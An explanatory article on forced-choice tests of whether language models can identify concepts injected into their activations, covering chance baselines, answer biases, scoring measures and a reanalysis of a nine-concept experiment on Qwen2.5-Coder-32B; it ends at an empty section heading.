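# Forced-choice tests of which concept a language model represents: chance baselines and answer biases

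## What a forced-choice concept test asks of a model

A forced-choice concept test gives a language model a list of concepts, such as "love", "bread" and "music", and requires it to pick the one that its internal state currently represents. The researcher has usually planted the right answer by altering numbers inside the model so that they encode one concept on the list. The prompt's wording stays the same whichever concept the researcher plants, so a correct choice can be evidence that the model used information from the altered numbers. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researcher constructs the list and scores the answers, because a model can also pick the right option through biases unrelated to the planted concept.

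Researchers use these tests mainly to study introspection, a model's ability to report accurately on its own internal states. Conversation alone is poor evidence of introspection, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and can produce similar descriptions whether or not anything inside them corresponds to the words. By planting a concept in the model, researchers can check its report against what they planted.

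### Tokens, activations and logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. The vector at a given token and layer is called the model's activation.

A language model moves information between tokens through attention. At every layer, it computes a key and a value for each token. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted towards the best matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. If a researcher alters the activations while the model processes the opening of a conversation, the alteration also affects the stored keys and values,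 which can influence later tokens after the researcher has stopped.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over all the tokens under comparison. To write text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. A researcher can also stop before any text appears and simply read the scores. Researchers sometimes apply the same conversion to the activation at an intermediate layer, a method known as the logit lens, to see which answer the model would favour at that depth.

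### Concept vectors and injection

A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers associate with one concept. The usual method comes from Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's models. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other words in the same request. The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common, including their format, and leaves roughly what is particular to the word.

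Injection adds this vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

The researcher must also choose which tokens to add it to. An injected run includes this addition, and a clean run uses the same prompt without it.

Values of α from different papers are not comparable because the papers scale the vectors differently. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used the vectors at their natural length, which averaged 4,664 (standard deviation 982) in Google's open-weight model Gemma3-27B. At the same α, some concepts are therefore injected noticeably more strongly than others. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, scaled each vector to length one and then multiplied it by the length of the activation it was to alter, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the activation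 itself. Under any convention, α can be too small or too large to be useful. Lindsey found that weak injections typically went unreported, while very strong ones produced garbled text or replies dominated by the concept.

The vector that a researcher derives from the word "love" and injects into a model may also carry other meanings for the model, as Lindsey concedes. One partial check is to inject the vector while the model writes freely and see what it writes about. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this before their experiments and found that their "cat" vector led the model to talk about cats unprompted. This check confirms that the vector can influence the topic of the output, but not that it means only "cat".

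### Naming the concept without a list

Later work builds on an experiment by Lindsey that used free naming, in which the model must come up with the concept on its own. Lindsey told the model that the researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its reply.

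Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim that a thought had been injected, and name the concept or something closely related. The claim also had to come no later than the first mention of the concept, because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong.

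Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models released in 2025, met this standard in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The production models never claimed to detect anything in 100 clean runs. The 20% is the highest result from a search over many layers and four strengths, so it describes performance under favourable settings. Each combination had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes. Still, ten correct names from an open vocabulary, with no false alarms, would be hard to get by luck.

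Free naming, however, requires a model both to detect an injection and to name the concept. A model may carry the concept in its activations and still answer that it detects nothing. Macar and colleagues separated the two abilities with a measure called forced identification. They began the model's answer with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model continue. In one experiment on 100 concepts, Gemma3-27B named the injected concept in 57.7% of these trials, but it reported an injection in only 39.5% of trials when it wrote the whole answer itself.

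Despite its name, forced identification is not a forced-choice test. The prepared opening commits the model to naming something, but it is given no candidates and may continue with any word, and a judge model must decide whether the continuation is close enough to the target. The model can also succeed without first recognising the injected concept. An injected "bread" vector can directly raise the score of the token "bread", and Macar and colleagues regard it as unsurprising when the model then writes that word. Lindsey makes the same point with a model that has begun a sentence with "I am thinking about" and must finish it somehow. An artificial push towards "love" makes it write that word, and the sentence is true even though the model had not recognised the state beforehand.

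### One trial with a list

A numbered list makes that path longer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran this kind of test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers. A single trial with "love" as the planted concept goes as follows.

The researchers add the "love" vector to the activations in layers 21 to 42 while the model processes an opening message and a fixed reply to it. The model stores the keys and values of those tokens, which the injection has altered. The researchers then remove the vector and send a new message saying that they may or may not have injected one of several concepts, followed by a numbered list. In the order printed in the paper, 0 stands for no injection, 1 for cats, 2 for bread, 3 for love, and the list continues up to 9 for music. They ask the model for the appropriate number.

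The correct option, here "love", is the target, and the wrong concepts are distractors. The digits are the option labels. An entry for "nothing was injected", such as number 0, is a none option.

The model doesn't need to generate any text after that. The researchers read the logits of the ten digits at the next position and ignore every other token. Suppose "3" has a logit of 12, "9" has 11 and each of the other eight digits has 8. Applied to these ten tokens alone, the formula above gives 66% for "3", 24% for "9" and about 1.2% for each of the others. The trial counts as correct because "3", the label for "love", has the highest logit. In their nine-concept experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept all the probabilities and averaged them over five shuffled versions of the list. Zou and colleagues, who had the model pick the location of an injection rather than its content, took only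 the allowed label with the highest logit.

The model answers with a digit, which separates this design from forced identification. A push towards the word "love" does not directly make the token "3" more likely, since "3" marks "love" in one shuffled list and "fear" in the next. To answer correctly, the model has to connect a trace of the injection with an entry in the list and then with that entry's label. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues write that this design rules out a simple tendency to emit the concept word, but that the injected representation may merely persist and match the entry, without any recognition that someone planted it. If the model answered with the concept words themselves, the test would not rule out even that tendency.

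### What the list gains and what it adds

The most obvious advantage of a forced choice is that it is easier to score than free text. In one of Lindsey's trials, after "ocean" was injected, the model denied having any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. A grader of free text needs a rule for such replies and another for near misses like "sea". When the model chooses from a list, its label either matches or does not. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their judge model may have introduced systematic biases into their results, and Zou and colleagues cite the unreliability of judges as a reason for reading labels instead. Reading the first output position also ensures that the model cannot infer the injection from its own reply, since it has not yet written anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimate that this takes several orders of magnitude less computation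 than drawing enough replies to measure small shifts in probability.

A list also fixes the number of possible answers, so accuracy can be compared with a chance baseline. Free naming has no such baseline, because nobody knows how many words the model was choosing among.

These gains come with two drawbacks. First, comparing the probabilities of ten digits always produces a top-scoring label, even when all ten are unlikely and the model's most probable next token is the start of a refusal. That label then looks like an answer, even though the model would have given none if left to write freely. Second, the list adds the names of the target and all the distractors to the prompt, and these names, their order and their labels can each affect the scores.

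Lindsey avoided most of this in a separate experiment by not showing the list to the model under test. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence and asked what word it thought of. He then gave the reply to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to pick the most related word from a list of ten that included the target. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and the list could not influence a reply that already existed. But this method again relied on a judge, which now made the forced choice.

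### Five things that can select an option

When the list does go to the model under test, at least five things can raise the score of the winning label. It helps to write them as a sum:

score of an option = information about the injected concept + position bias + label bias + default preference + cue

These terms are a way to keep track of what affects the answers, not a theory of how models compute. They may well interact. For example, a strong injection could weaken an answer bias that is clear in runs without injection.

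The test is meant to measure the term for information about the injected concept. This is the only term that depends on which concept the researcher injects. It rises for "love" with the "love" vector and for "music" with the "music" vector.

Position bias is a preference for options at certain places in the list, such as first or last, regardless of their content. Label bias is a preference for certain labels, such as the digit 3 or the letter A, regardless of which option they mark. The two cannot be told apart in an ordinary numbered list, because the third entry is always numbered 3. Shuffling the concepts does not help, since each label stays in its place. Zou and colleagues shuffled the labels themselves, so that a label no longer always appeared at the same position.

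A model with a default answer favors a particular concept wherever it appears in the list. The clearest example comes from free naming, where Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that correct guesses appeared later in the replies than wrong ones. They suggest that the model defaults to "apple" unless the injection is strong enough to change its answer. If "apple" were on a list, such a model might choose it at any position and under any label.

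The remaining source is a cue from the list or the surrounding prompt, an effect known as priming. Printing the word "love" may make the model more likely to answer "love", and so may a related word nearby. Some cues are much less obvious. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials in the prompt and found that the heading "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report an injected thought about apples. The number has no obvious connection to apples, and a researcher who had used only that heading could easily have mistaken the effect for a fixed default.

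Any of these biases can hide a correct answer as well as produce one. In the invented scores from earlier, "love" is injected and its number, "3", beats "9", the number for "music", by 12 to 11. If the model also has a standing preference for "music" that adds 1.5 to the score of "9", then "9" wins with 12.5. The trial counts as a failure, although the injection raised the score of "love" as much as before. If "music" is injected instead, the same preference may be enough to produce a correct answer without any information from the injection.

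## Chance rates and how to score the answers

A forced-choice test can have a known chance rate even when the model is heavily biased, because the correct answers the model gains and loses by consistently preferring some answers can cancel out over the whole experiment.

### When chance is one in m

Let π(c) be the share of trials in which the researcher injects concept c, and q(c) the share of answers that name it. If the answers carry no information about the target, c is both the target and the answer with probability π(c) × q(c). Adding up over all the concepts gives

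expected accuracy = Σ π(c) q(c)

If the researcher injects m concepts equally often, every π(c) equals 1/m. The shares q(c) add up to 1 because the model must choose one of the concepts. The expected accuracy is therefore 1/m, even if the model chooses some concepts far more often than others. With nine concepts, it is 11.1%.

The result depends on each concept being the target equally often. If "programming" is the target in 30% of trials, a model that always answers "programming" scores 30%. Likewise, if the target comes first in the list in 30% of trials, a model that always picks the first option scores 30%. Researchers can prevent this by balancing the targets and randomizing the order of the options independently of the target.

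Selecting concepts or prompts after seeing the results is harder to spot. A researcher who keeps the concepts with the most correct answers and compares their accuracy with 1/m is using the wrong baseline, since any biased model scores well on the concept it picks most often. Choosing among prompts has a similar effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of instructions and background documents, and their headline figure of 1.66 bits of mutual information is the highest of the 24. With instructions that correctly described the injection, the figure was 0.61 bits without a background document and 1.05 bits with one arguing that models can introspect. The usual remedy is to choose concepts and prompts on one set of trials and measure accuracy on another. Even then, the accuracy applies only to concepts like those chosen. This limitation matters for the results of Zou and colleagues,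 who screened their concepts with the same prompt they used in the final evaluation.

### Accuracy and mutual information

Suppose a researcher injects each of nine concepts in 100 trials. The table shows four invented models. The third always answers with the next concept in a fixed cycle, so it answers "bread" when the researcher injects cats, "love" for bread, and so on, back to "cats" for music.

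| How the model answers | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on "programming" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "programming" | 11.1% | 100% | 0 bits |
| "Love" for love, "programming" for everything else | 22.2% | 100% | 0.50 bits |
| Next concept in a fixed cycle | 0% | 0% | 3.17 bits |
| Always correct | 100% | 100% | 3.17 bits |

To compute the last column, write P(j | i) for the share of trials with target i in which the model answers j. A table of these shares, with one row per target and one column per answer, is a confusion matrix. The background rate of an answer is its average over all the rows:

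B(j) = (1/m) Σ P(j | i), summed over the targets i

For equally frequent targets, mutual information is then

I = (1/m) Σ Σ P(j | i) log₂ [P(j | i) / B(j)]

summed over all targets and answers, with empty cells counting as zero. A model that always answers "programming" does so equally often for every target, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In the cyclic model each answer occurs for only one target. The ratio is 1 divided by 1/9, and log₂ 9 is 3.17 bits, the most that nine equally likely concepts allow.

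Accuracy is the share of answers that name the injected concept. Mutual information measures how well someone with the whole confusion matrix could infer the injected concept from the answer. For the cyclic model, that person would always infer the right concept, even though every answer names the wrong one. High mutual information is therefore not enough to show that a model picks the right concept. Nine fixed random vectors would also yield mutual information if each happened to push the model towards a different entry in the list.

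### Correction for guessing and lift

Accuracy looks different once guesses are taken out. Suppose the model knows the target in a share k of trials and guesses evenly in the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

An accuracy of 20% on nine concepts corresponds to k = 10%. The formula also works for uneven guesses if accuracy is averaged over equally frequent targets and k is the same for all of them. It fails for a single concept, because lucky guesses inflate the estimate of k for a concept that is guessed more often than the others.

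Lift allows for such favourites by dividing a concept's accuracy by its background rate:

lift(c) = P(c | c) / B(c)

In the table's second row, the model is right every time on both "love" and "programming". "Love" has a background rate of 1/9 and a lift of 9, the maximum for nine concepts. "Programming" has a background rate of 8/9 and a lift of only 1.1, because the model chooses it for almost everything.

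Lift also has a weakness: it can be far higher for a rarely guessed concept than for a often guessed one, even when the model represents both equally well. Suppose again that the model identifies the target without guessing in 10% of trials, whatever the concept. If it never guesses "fear", it gets "fear" right in 10% of the relevant trials against a background of 1.1%, a lift of 9. If half its guesses are "programming", it gets that concept right in 55% of trials against a background of 46.1%, a lift of 1.2. Subtracting the background from the accuracy avoids the problem here, since the difference is k(1 − 1/m), or 8.9 percentage points, in both cases. It is safest to report each concept's accuracy and background rate along with its lift.

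### Top answers and averaged probabilities

A confusion matrix can hold counts of the model's top answers or averages of the probabilities it gave to every option, and these can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model always gives the correct option a probability of 12% and each of the eight wrong ones 11%. Counting top answers gives 100% accuracy and 3.17 bits of mutual information, while averaging the probabilities gives 12% accuracy and about 0.0006 bits.

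Counting top answers measures how often the target gets the highest score, however small the margin. Averaging the target's probability gives the accuracy expected if the software sampled its answers from those probabilities. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged probabilities, so a 39% entry for the correct digit in their matrix is its average probability, not the share of trials in which it ranked first.

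The choice also affects the noise in the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score where possible, because this removes the randomness of drawing an answer. He advises against removing it by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the model always gives its most probable answer, which can change the expected score. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. Its expected score is 67% with random draws and 75% at temperature zero.

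### Why small samples inflate mutual information

When researchers estimate mutual information from a limited number of answers, the result tends to be too high. Suppose a model guesses at random. By luck, it will answer "bread" slightly more often in the "love" trials than in the "fear" trials, and the formula treats that difference as information. Since mutual information cannot be negative, errors in the other direction cannot cancel it, as *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains. A standard approximation for the excess, with m targets, m answers and N trials in total, is

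excess ≈ (m − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

For nine concepts, this comes to about half a bit with 90 trials and 0.05 bits with 900. The excess grows with the number of options, so comparing results from lists of different lengths is risky. In *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, a study of the mouse auditory system, the estimates rose with the number of response classes even for artificial random responses that contained no information.

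Neuroscientists commonly correct for this by shuffling. They randomly reassign the targets to the answers, recompute the mutual information, repeat this many times and subtract the average shuffled value from the original estimate. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used 100 shuffles and counted a result as significant only if it exceeded the largest shuffled value. According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, the correction gives slightly low estimates when the true information is high, but it matters most when the true information is low, which is also when researchers are most tempted to accept a false positive.

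Averaged probabilities have no noise from sampling answers, so the approximation above does not apply to them directly. They can still differ between targets by chance if the researcher uses only a few list orders or a few versions of each concept vector.

### Adding a none option

Once the list includes "no injection", the model no longer has to name a concept, and the shares q(c) add up to less than 1. Call their sum r, the rate at which the model names any concept in injected runs. The chance rate becomes

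chance accuracy = r / m

If a model names one of nine concepts in 40% of injected runs, its chance accuracy is 40% divided by nine, or 4.4%, rather than the 10% that a list of ten entries would suggest. An accuracy of 8% is therefore nearly twice chance, though it would look like a failure against 10%. The researcher has to measure the naming rate, r, in injected runs because an injection can make the model more willing to name something without affecting which concept it names.

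Even r/m can be too low as a chance rate if some injections are easier to detect than others. Suppose a model detects only the "programming" vector, perhaps because it is unusually strong, but would answer "programming" for any vector it detected. It names a concept in one ninth of injected runs, so r/m is 1.2%, but its accuracy is 11.1%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the none option before computing mutual information and rescaled the remaining probabilities in each row to sum to 1. This restores the baseline of 1/m but hides how much probability the model gave to the none option. If "no injection" gets 99% and "love" gets 0.9%, the rescaled figure for "love" is 90%.

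Clean trials need a separate score because "no injection" is the correct answer there. If half the trials are clean, a model that always answers "no injection" scores 50% overall without identifying a concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), an injection study of models that process both images and text, reports the two scores separately. Its best-performing model, Gemma-3-27B, detected and named the injected concept in 34.7% of trials at the best setting, and reported an injection in only three of 972 clean trials. Because there was no fixed list of options to set a chance rate, the researchers also scored the answers against unrelated concepts paired with the real targets, and found no matches. The same check works for forced-choice tests when the conditions for a 1/m chance rate are in doubt.

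### Comparing lists of different lengths with d′

An accuracy of 50% is chance level with two options but a strong result with nine. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets and later Macmillan and Creelman set out in standard textbooks, offers a common scale called d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each option produces evidence that varies randomly from trial to trial. The evidence follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for a wrong option and on d′ for the target. The observer picks the option with the most evidence.

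The probability of a correct answer is then the probability that the target's evidence exceeds that of all m − 1 wrong options:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ(x − d′) is the height of the target's curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that one wrong option falls below x. Raising Φ(x) to the power m − 1 gives the probability that all the wrong options do. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979) solved this equation numerically in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*. With two options, 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. With nine options, 20% correct corresponds to 0.44 and 50% correct to 1.41, so by this measure 50% on nine options is better than 75% on two.

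The equation assumes that the model has no preference among the wrong options, which is false for a model with a default answer. When d′ = 0, a preference leaves the average accuracy at 1/m, but when the model does have information, the preference makes it miss targets it could have identified. The table then gives a d′ that is too low on average but too high for the favoured option alone.

Forced choice does not reliably remove such preferences in people, although psychologists long hoped it would. In a common version, a faint signal appears in one of two time intervals and the observer says which. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories, ran one of their own, and found little evidence that the procedure is unbiased. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) likewise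 found strong and widespread order effects in published data, possibly because observers are sometimes undecided and then tend to guess the same interval. A model with such guessing and a model with a constant bias fitted the data equally well but gave different estimates of sensitivity. The paper recommends letting observers say that they are undecided.

The preference is clearest when the options don't differ. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, listeners had to pick the odd one out of three identical sounds. They chose the first in 37.7% of trials, the second in 33.8% and the third in 28.6%, and 15 of the 17 listeners had a preference. According to *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, fixed preferences are less of a problem in forced-choice tasks than the influence of earlier trials. If a language model gets each trial in a new conversation,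 earlier trials can't influence its answers, but fixed preferences still can.

In a forced choice, an observer can also score well on an option it cannot detect at all. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, describe an observer who can see a stimulus at only one of two locations and reports the other location whenever they see nothing. Similarly, a model that recognizes only "love" and must choose between "love" and "bread" can answer "bread" by elimination and score 100% on both. Sridharan and colleagues add trials without a stimulus and let the observer report that there was none. If the observer guesses a location on one of these trials, the guess counts as a false alarm. They then estimate sensitivity and bias separately for each option. In their simulations, ignoring either the bias or the trials without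 a stimulus led to systematically wrong estimates of sensitivity.

### Trials that share a concept

More trials make all these scores more precise, but repeating the same concept helps less than it seems to. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts. Gemma3-27B reported an injection in at least 90% of the trials for 55 concepts and in none for 63 others. After a few trials with one of these concepts, the next result is largely predictable.

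Take a model that always identifies three of nine concepts and never the other six, with 100 trials each. Its accuracy is 33.3%. If the 900 trials were independent, the standard error, which indicates how far the result would typically vary if the experiment were repeated, would be 1.6 percentage points. Treating each concept as a single observation gives 15.7 points, ten times as much. Most real cases lie in between. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the survey statistician's formula for them:

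design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of trials per concept and ρ is the correlation between trials with the same concept. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. With 100 trials per concept and ρ = 0.5, the 900 trials are worth about 18.

Miller computes a clustered standard error by adding the products of the deviations within each group to the ordinary formula. For one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. He also shows that repeating the same questions eventually stops helping, because it averages out the randomness within each question but not the differences between questions.

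A researcher can show that these nine vectors affect the answers by running many trials with each, but needs many concepts to say something about concepts in general. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample over concepts. The researcher draws nine concepts at random from the nine, allowing repeats, takes all the trials of each, computes the accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way. The method suits accuracy better than mutual information, whose maximum changes with the number of different concepts in each draw.

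Nine concepts is a small number for any of these methods. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups the false positive rate is 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group when data are scarce. No formula can correct a biased choice of concepts, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that they picked their nine by hand.

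### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The researcher reassigns the targets at random, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of reassignments that score at least as well as the real assignment. The conclusions the test can support depend on what the researcher shuffles.

The model described earlier, which answers "love" for love and "programming" for everything else, has an accuracy of 22.2%. Shuffling the 900 trials individually almost never reproduces this accuracy, so the p-value is tiny, which shows that the "love" vector affects the answers. The researcher can instead keep the 100 answers for each vector together and shuffle only the nine target names. The block of "love" answers then receives the name "love" in one ninth of the reassignments, and the accuracy is 22.2% in all of these, so the p-value is 0.11. This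 test treats the 100 correct answers for "love" as one match between a vector and its name, which could be luck.

If a model gave a different, consistent answer for each of the nine vectors, three or more matches would occur by chance about 8% of the time and four or more about 2%, so it would need at least four to pass the usual 5% threshold. To test mutual information, the researcher has to shuffle individual trials, because shuffling whole blocks only exchanges the names of the rows, which leaves mutual information unchanged.

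The same principle applies to comparisons between prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts under which their model detected injections more readily also yielded more mutual information, with a correlation of 0.68 over the 24 prompts. Many of these prompts shared text, because they combined four sets of instructions with six document conditions. The researchers therefore shuffled whole sets of instructions and whole document conditions, in all 17,280 possible ways, and obtained a p-value of 0.007.

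Testing many prompts or concepts separately also makes false positives more likely. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, the probability of at least one false positive is 71%. Holm's procedure corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the 24 p-values to be below 5% divided by 24, or about 0.2%, the next smallest to be below 5% divided by 23, and so on until one fails. *evalci* applies the procedure to every comparison made, not just the ones a researcher chooses to report.

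## Experiments that inject a concept and offer a list

Many of these scoring problems arise in the nine-concept experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They injected a concept's vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, removed it, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a shuffled list. The injection clearly affected the answers, but most of the correct answers were for just two of the nine concepts.

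### How the researchers ran the test

To make the vector for "love", the researchers had the model process pairs of requests, one to talk about love and the other to talk about anything, and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. They made ten versions of each vector from different random seeds and injected them at strength 20. The fixed reply after the opening message was an empty pair of curly brackets, and they sent the list with the question "Which concept, if any, did I inject?"

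The opening message had 24 versions, one for each combination of four descriptions of the intervention and six background conditions. One description correctly stated that the researcher injects concepts into activations. Another falsely stated that the researcher had retrained the model's weights to favour a concept. A third, vaguer description mentioned only making a concept "more salient", and a poetic one described concepts that echo and linger. As background, the model received one of five documents or none. The documents were an explanation of how a model could access its earlier states, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about balcony gardening, a short history of introspection in psychology, and meaningless Latin filler.

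The argument in a document can make the model more likely to report an injection, but the document's length also gives the vector more tokens to act on, as Pearson-Vogel, writing as vgel (2025), notes in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post about the same model. The filler text helps separate the two effects because it adds length without an argument.

### Which concepts the model picked

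Pearson-Vogel and colleagues give detailed results for the prompt that combines the correct description with the document on how models can introspect. With this prompt, the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer was 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17. The first three columns of figures below come from their paper. The last column shows how often a concept had been injected when the model gave it as the answer. This share is the lift divided by nine, because the researchers injected all nine concepts equally often.

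| Concept | Chosen when injected | Background rate | Lift | Share of its answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 | 26% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 | 33% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 | 89% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 | 21% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 | 73% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 | 6% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 | 38% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 | 23% |
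| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 | 11% |

These figures are all averaged probabilities, not counts of top answers. The mean of the first column is 29.7%, above the 11.1% expected by chance. After correction for guessing, that mean corresponds to identifying the concept in about 21% of runs.

Programming and truth account for 73% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the other seven concepts averages only 10.2%, but this is well above their average background rate of 3.6%. It is close to the rate expected from uniform guessing, which is the wrong baseline here because the model rarely chose any of these concepts.

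The evidence is clearest for "love". The model chose it in 38.9% of the runs with the "love" vector and in about 0.6% of the others. The lift for "love" is 8.1, close to the maximum of 9, so someone who saw that answer could be fairly confident that it was correct. For "fear", the rates were 10.2% and about 0.5%. The model chose "bread" no more often when bread was injected than it did on average, and it chose "death" less often when death was injected than it did on average.

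The result for programming is harder to interpret. The model chose "programming" in 99.7% of the runs with the programming vector, but also in about 36% of the runs with other vectors. The simplest explanation is that the programming vector raises the score of "programming". But this model is specialised for writing code, and it might choose "programming" without any injection. In that case, the programming vector may add nothing, and the other vectors would make the model give its default answer less often, some more so than others. The answers depend on the injection under both explanations, but the model identifies programming only under the first. Comparing injected runs with clean runs of the same list, with the none option removed from both, would help to decide between the two explanations.

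A stricter way to score the table is to count only the most probable answer for each vector. That answer is correct for only two of the nine vectors, programming and truth. With "love" injected, the model gave "truth" more probability than "love", and with "fear" injected, it gave "death" more than "fear". Two matches out of nine are weak evidence, since randomly reassigning the nine names to the vectors would produce at least two matches about a quarter of the time. The evidence for concept-specific information therefore comes largely from the probabilities, especially those for love and fear.

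The mutual information of 1.05 bits is also easy to overrate, because a model that could only sort the nine concepts into a group of four and a group of five, without error, would reach 0.99 bits. The highest figure in the study, 1.66 bits, is slightly more than the 1.58 bits that perfect sorting into three groups of three would give.

### Reading the answer at layer 62

The researchers used the logit lens to read the scores in the table at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's final output. Mutual information was close to its peak at that layer under most prompts. It fell sharply over the last two layers, so an experimenter who let the model answer normally would have recovered less information about the concept.

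Answers to the yes-or-no question about whether an injection had taken place followed a similar pattern. Although the injection ended at layer 42, it did not noticeably raise the probability of "yes" until around layer 48. The gap between injected and clean runs was widest at layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approached 100% in injected runs, and then shrank before the output. In the earlier experiments, vgel found some of this late rise even in clean runs, between layer 52 and layers 60 to 62, and warned that the logit lens can be misleading.

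Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the late loss. Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, the pretraining text may have made such claims unlikely, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no". They tested none of these explanations, but they point to a result by Macar and colleagues that fits the first. Removing directions associated with refusal from Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

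A tendency to deny injections does not fully explain the loss in the list test. If the last layers only raised the score of "no injection", the relative scores of the nine concepts would stay the same, and removing that option and rescaling would give about the same mutual information as before. The mutual information still drops, so the last layers must also change the concepts' relative scores.

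The choice of layer probably exaggerates the amount of information at layer 62 only slightly, since the peak falls in nearly the same place under most prompts. It matters more for interpreting the result, because a layer-62 score shows that the model contains information about the concept and that its own output weights can turn that information into a digit, but not that the model would report the concept if asked.

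### The other choices behind the headline figure

Removing the none option similarly affects how the list answers should be interpreted. With the correct description and no document, the model almost always denied the injection, giving "yes" a probability of 0.3% in injected runs and 0.2% in clean ones. The list answers still carried 0.61 bits of information. They show which concept the model favours when it can't answer that nothing was injected. The 99.7% for programming is likewise a share of what remains after the researchers discarded the none option.

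The figure of 1.66 bits is the highest of 24 results and comes from combining the poetic description with the text on human psychology. The other results with the poetic description are all at least 1.21 bits, while the lowest in the whole study is 0.52. A forum post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues on an earlier version with 16 prompts gives a maximum of 1.36 bits. The later version added the gardening and psychology texts, and the psychology text produced the new maximum. Trying more prompts could raise the maximum again without any change in the model.

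The prompt also affects which concepts the model gets right. With the prompt that produced 1.66 bits, the model chose "death" in 89% of the runs with the "death" vector, compared with 5.9% in the table above. Accuracy remained high for programming (99.9%) and truth (86%), and the model never identified cats or bread. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could conclude that the model recognises death or that it doesn't, depending on the prompt.

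The researchers averaged each result over five shuffled lists, which is too few to put every concept at all ten positions. The effect of this depends on whether all the concepts shared the same five orders. If they did, the estimated mutual information for a model that always answered "3" would be zero, because it would pick the same concepts for every vector. If each concept had its own five orders, "3" would correspond to different concepts for different vectors, and the estimate for the same model would be more than one bit in a single set of runs. Pooling ten sets with new orders would reduce this to about 0.1 bits.

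This is an extreme case, and it cannot explain the main results. The number for programming changes from list to list, so a model that followed the numbers and ignored the concepts could not give programming 99.7% over many shuffled lists. Small entries, such as those for cats and creativity, could still shift noticeably if a concept happened to fall at a favoured position once or twice more than the others.

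vgel and colleagues report that they picked the nine concepts from a longer list before running the identification experiment, partly because the model had detected them well. They also tried, without success, to find a better list by measuring how far apart the concepts' embeddings (numerical representations of their meanings) were. They regard the mutual information as a lower bound on what a better list could achieve. That is reasonable as a claim about the best possible list, but the result could be lower for a random sample of concepts.

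### Two larger models

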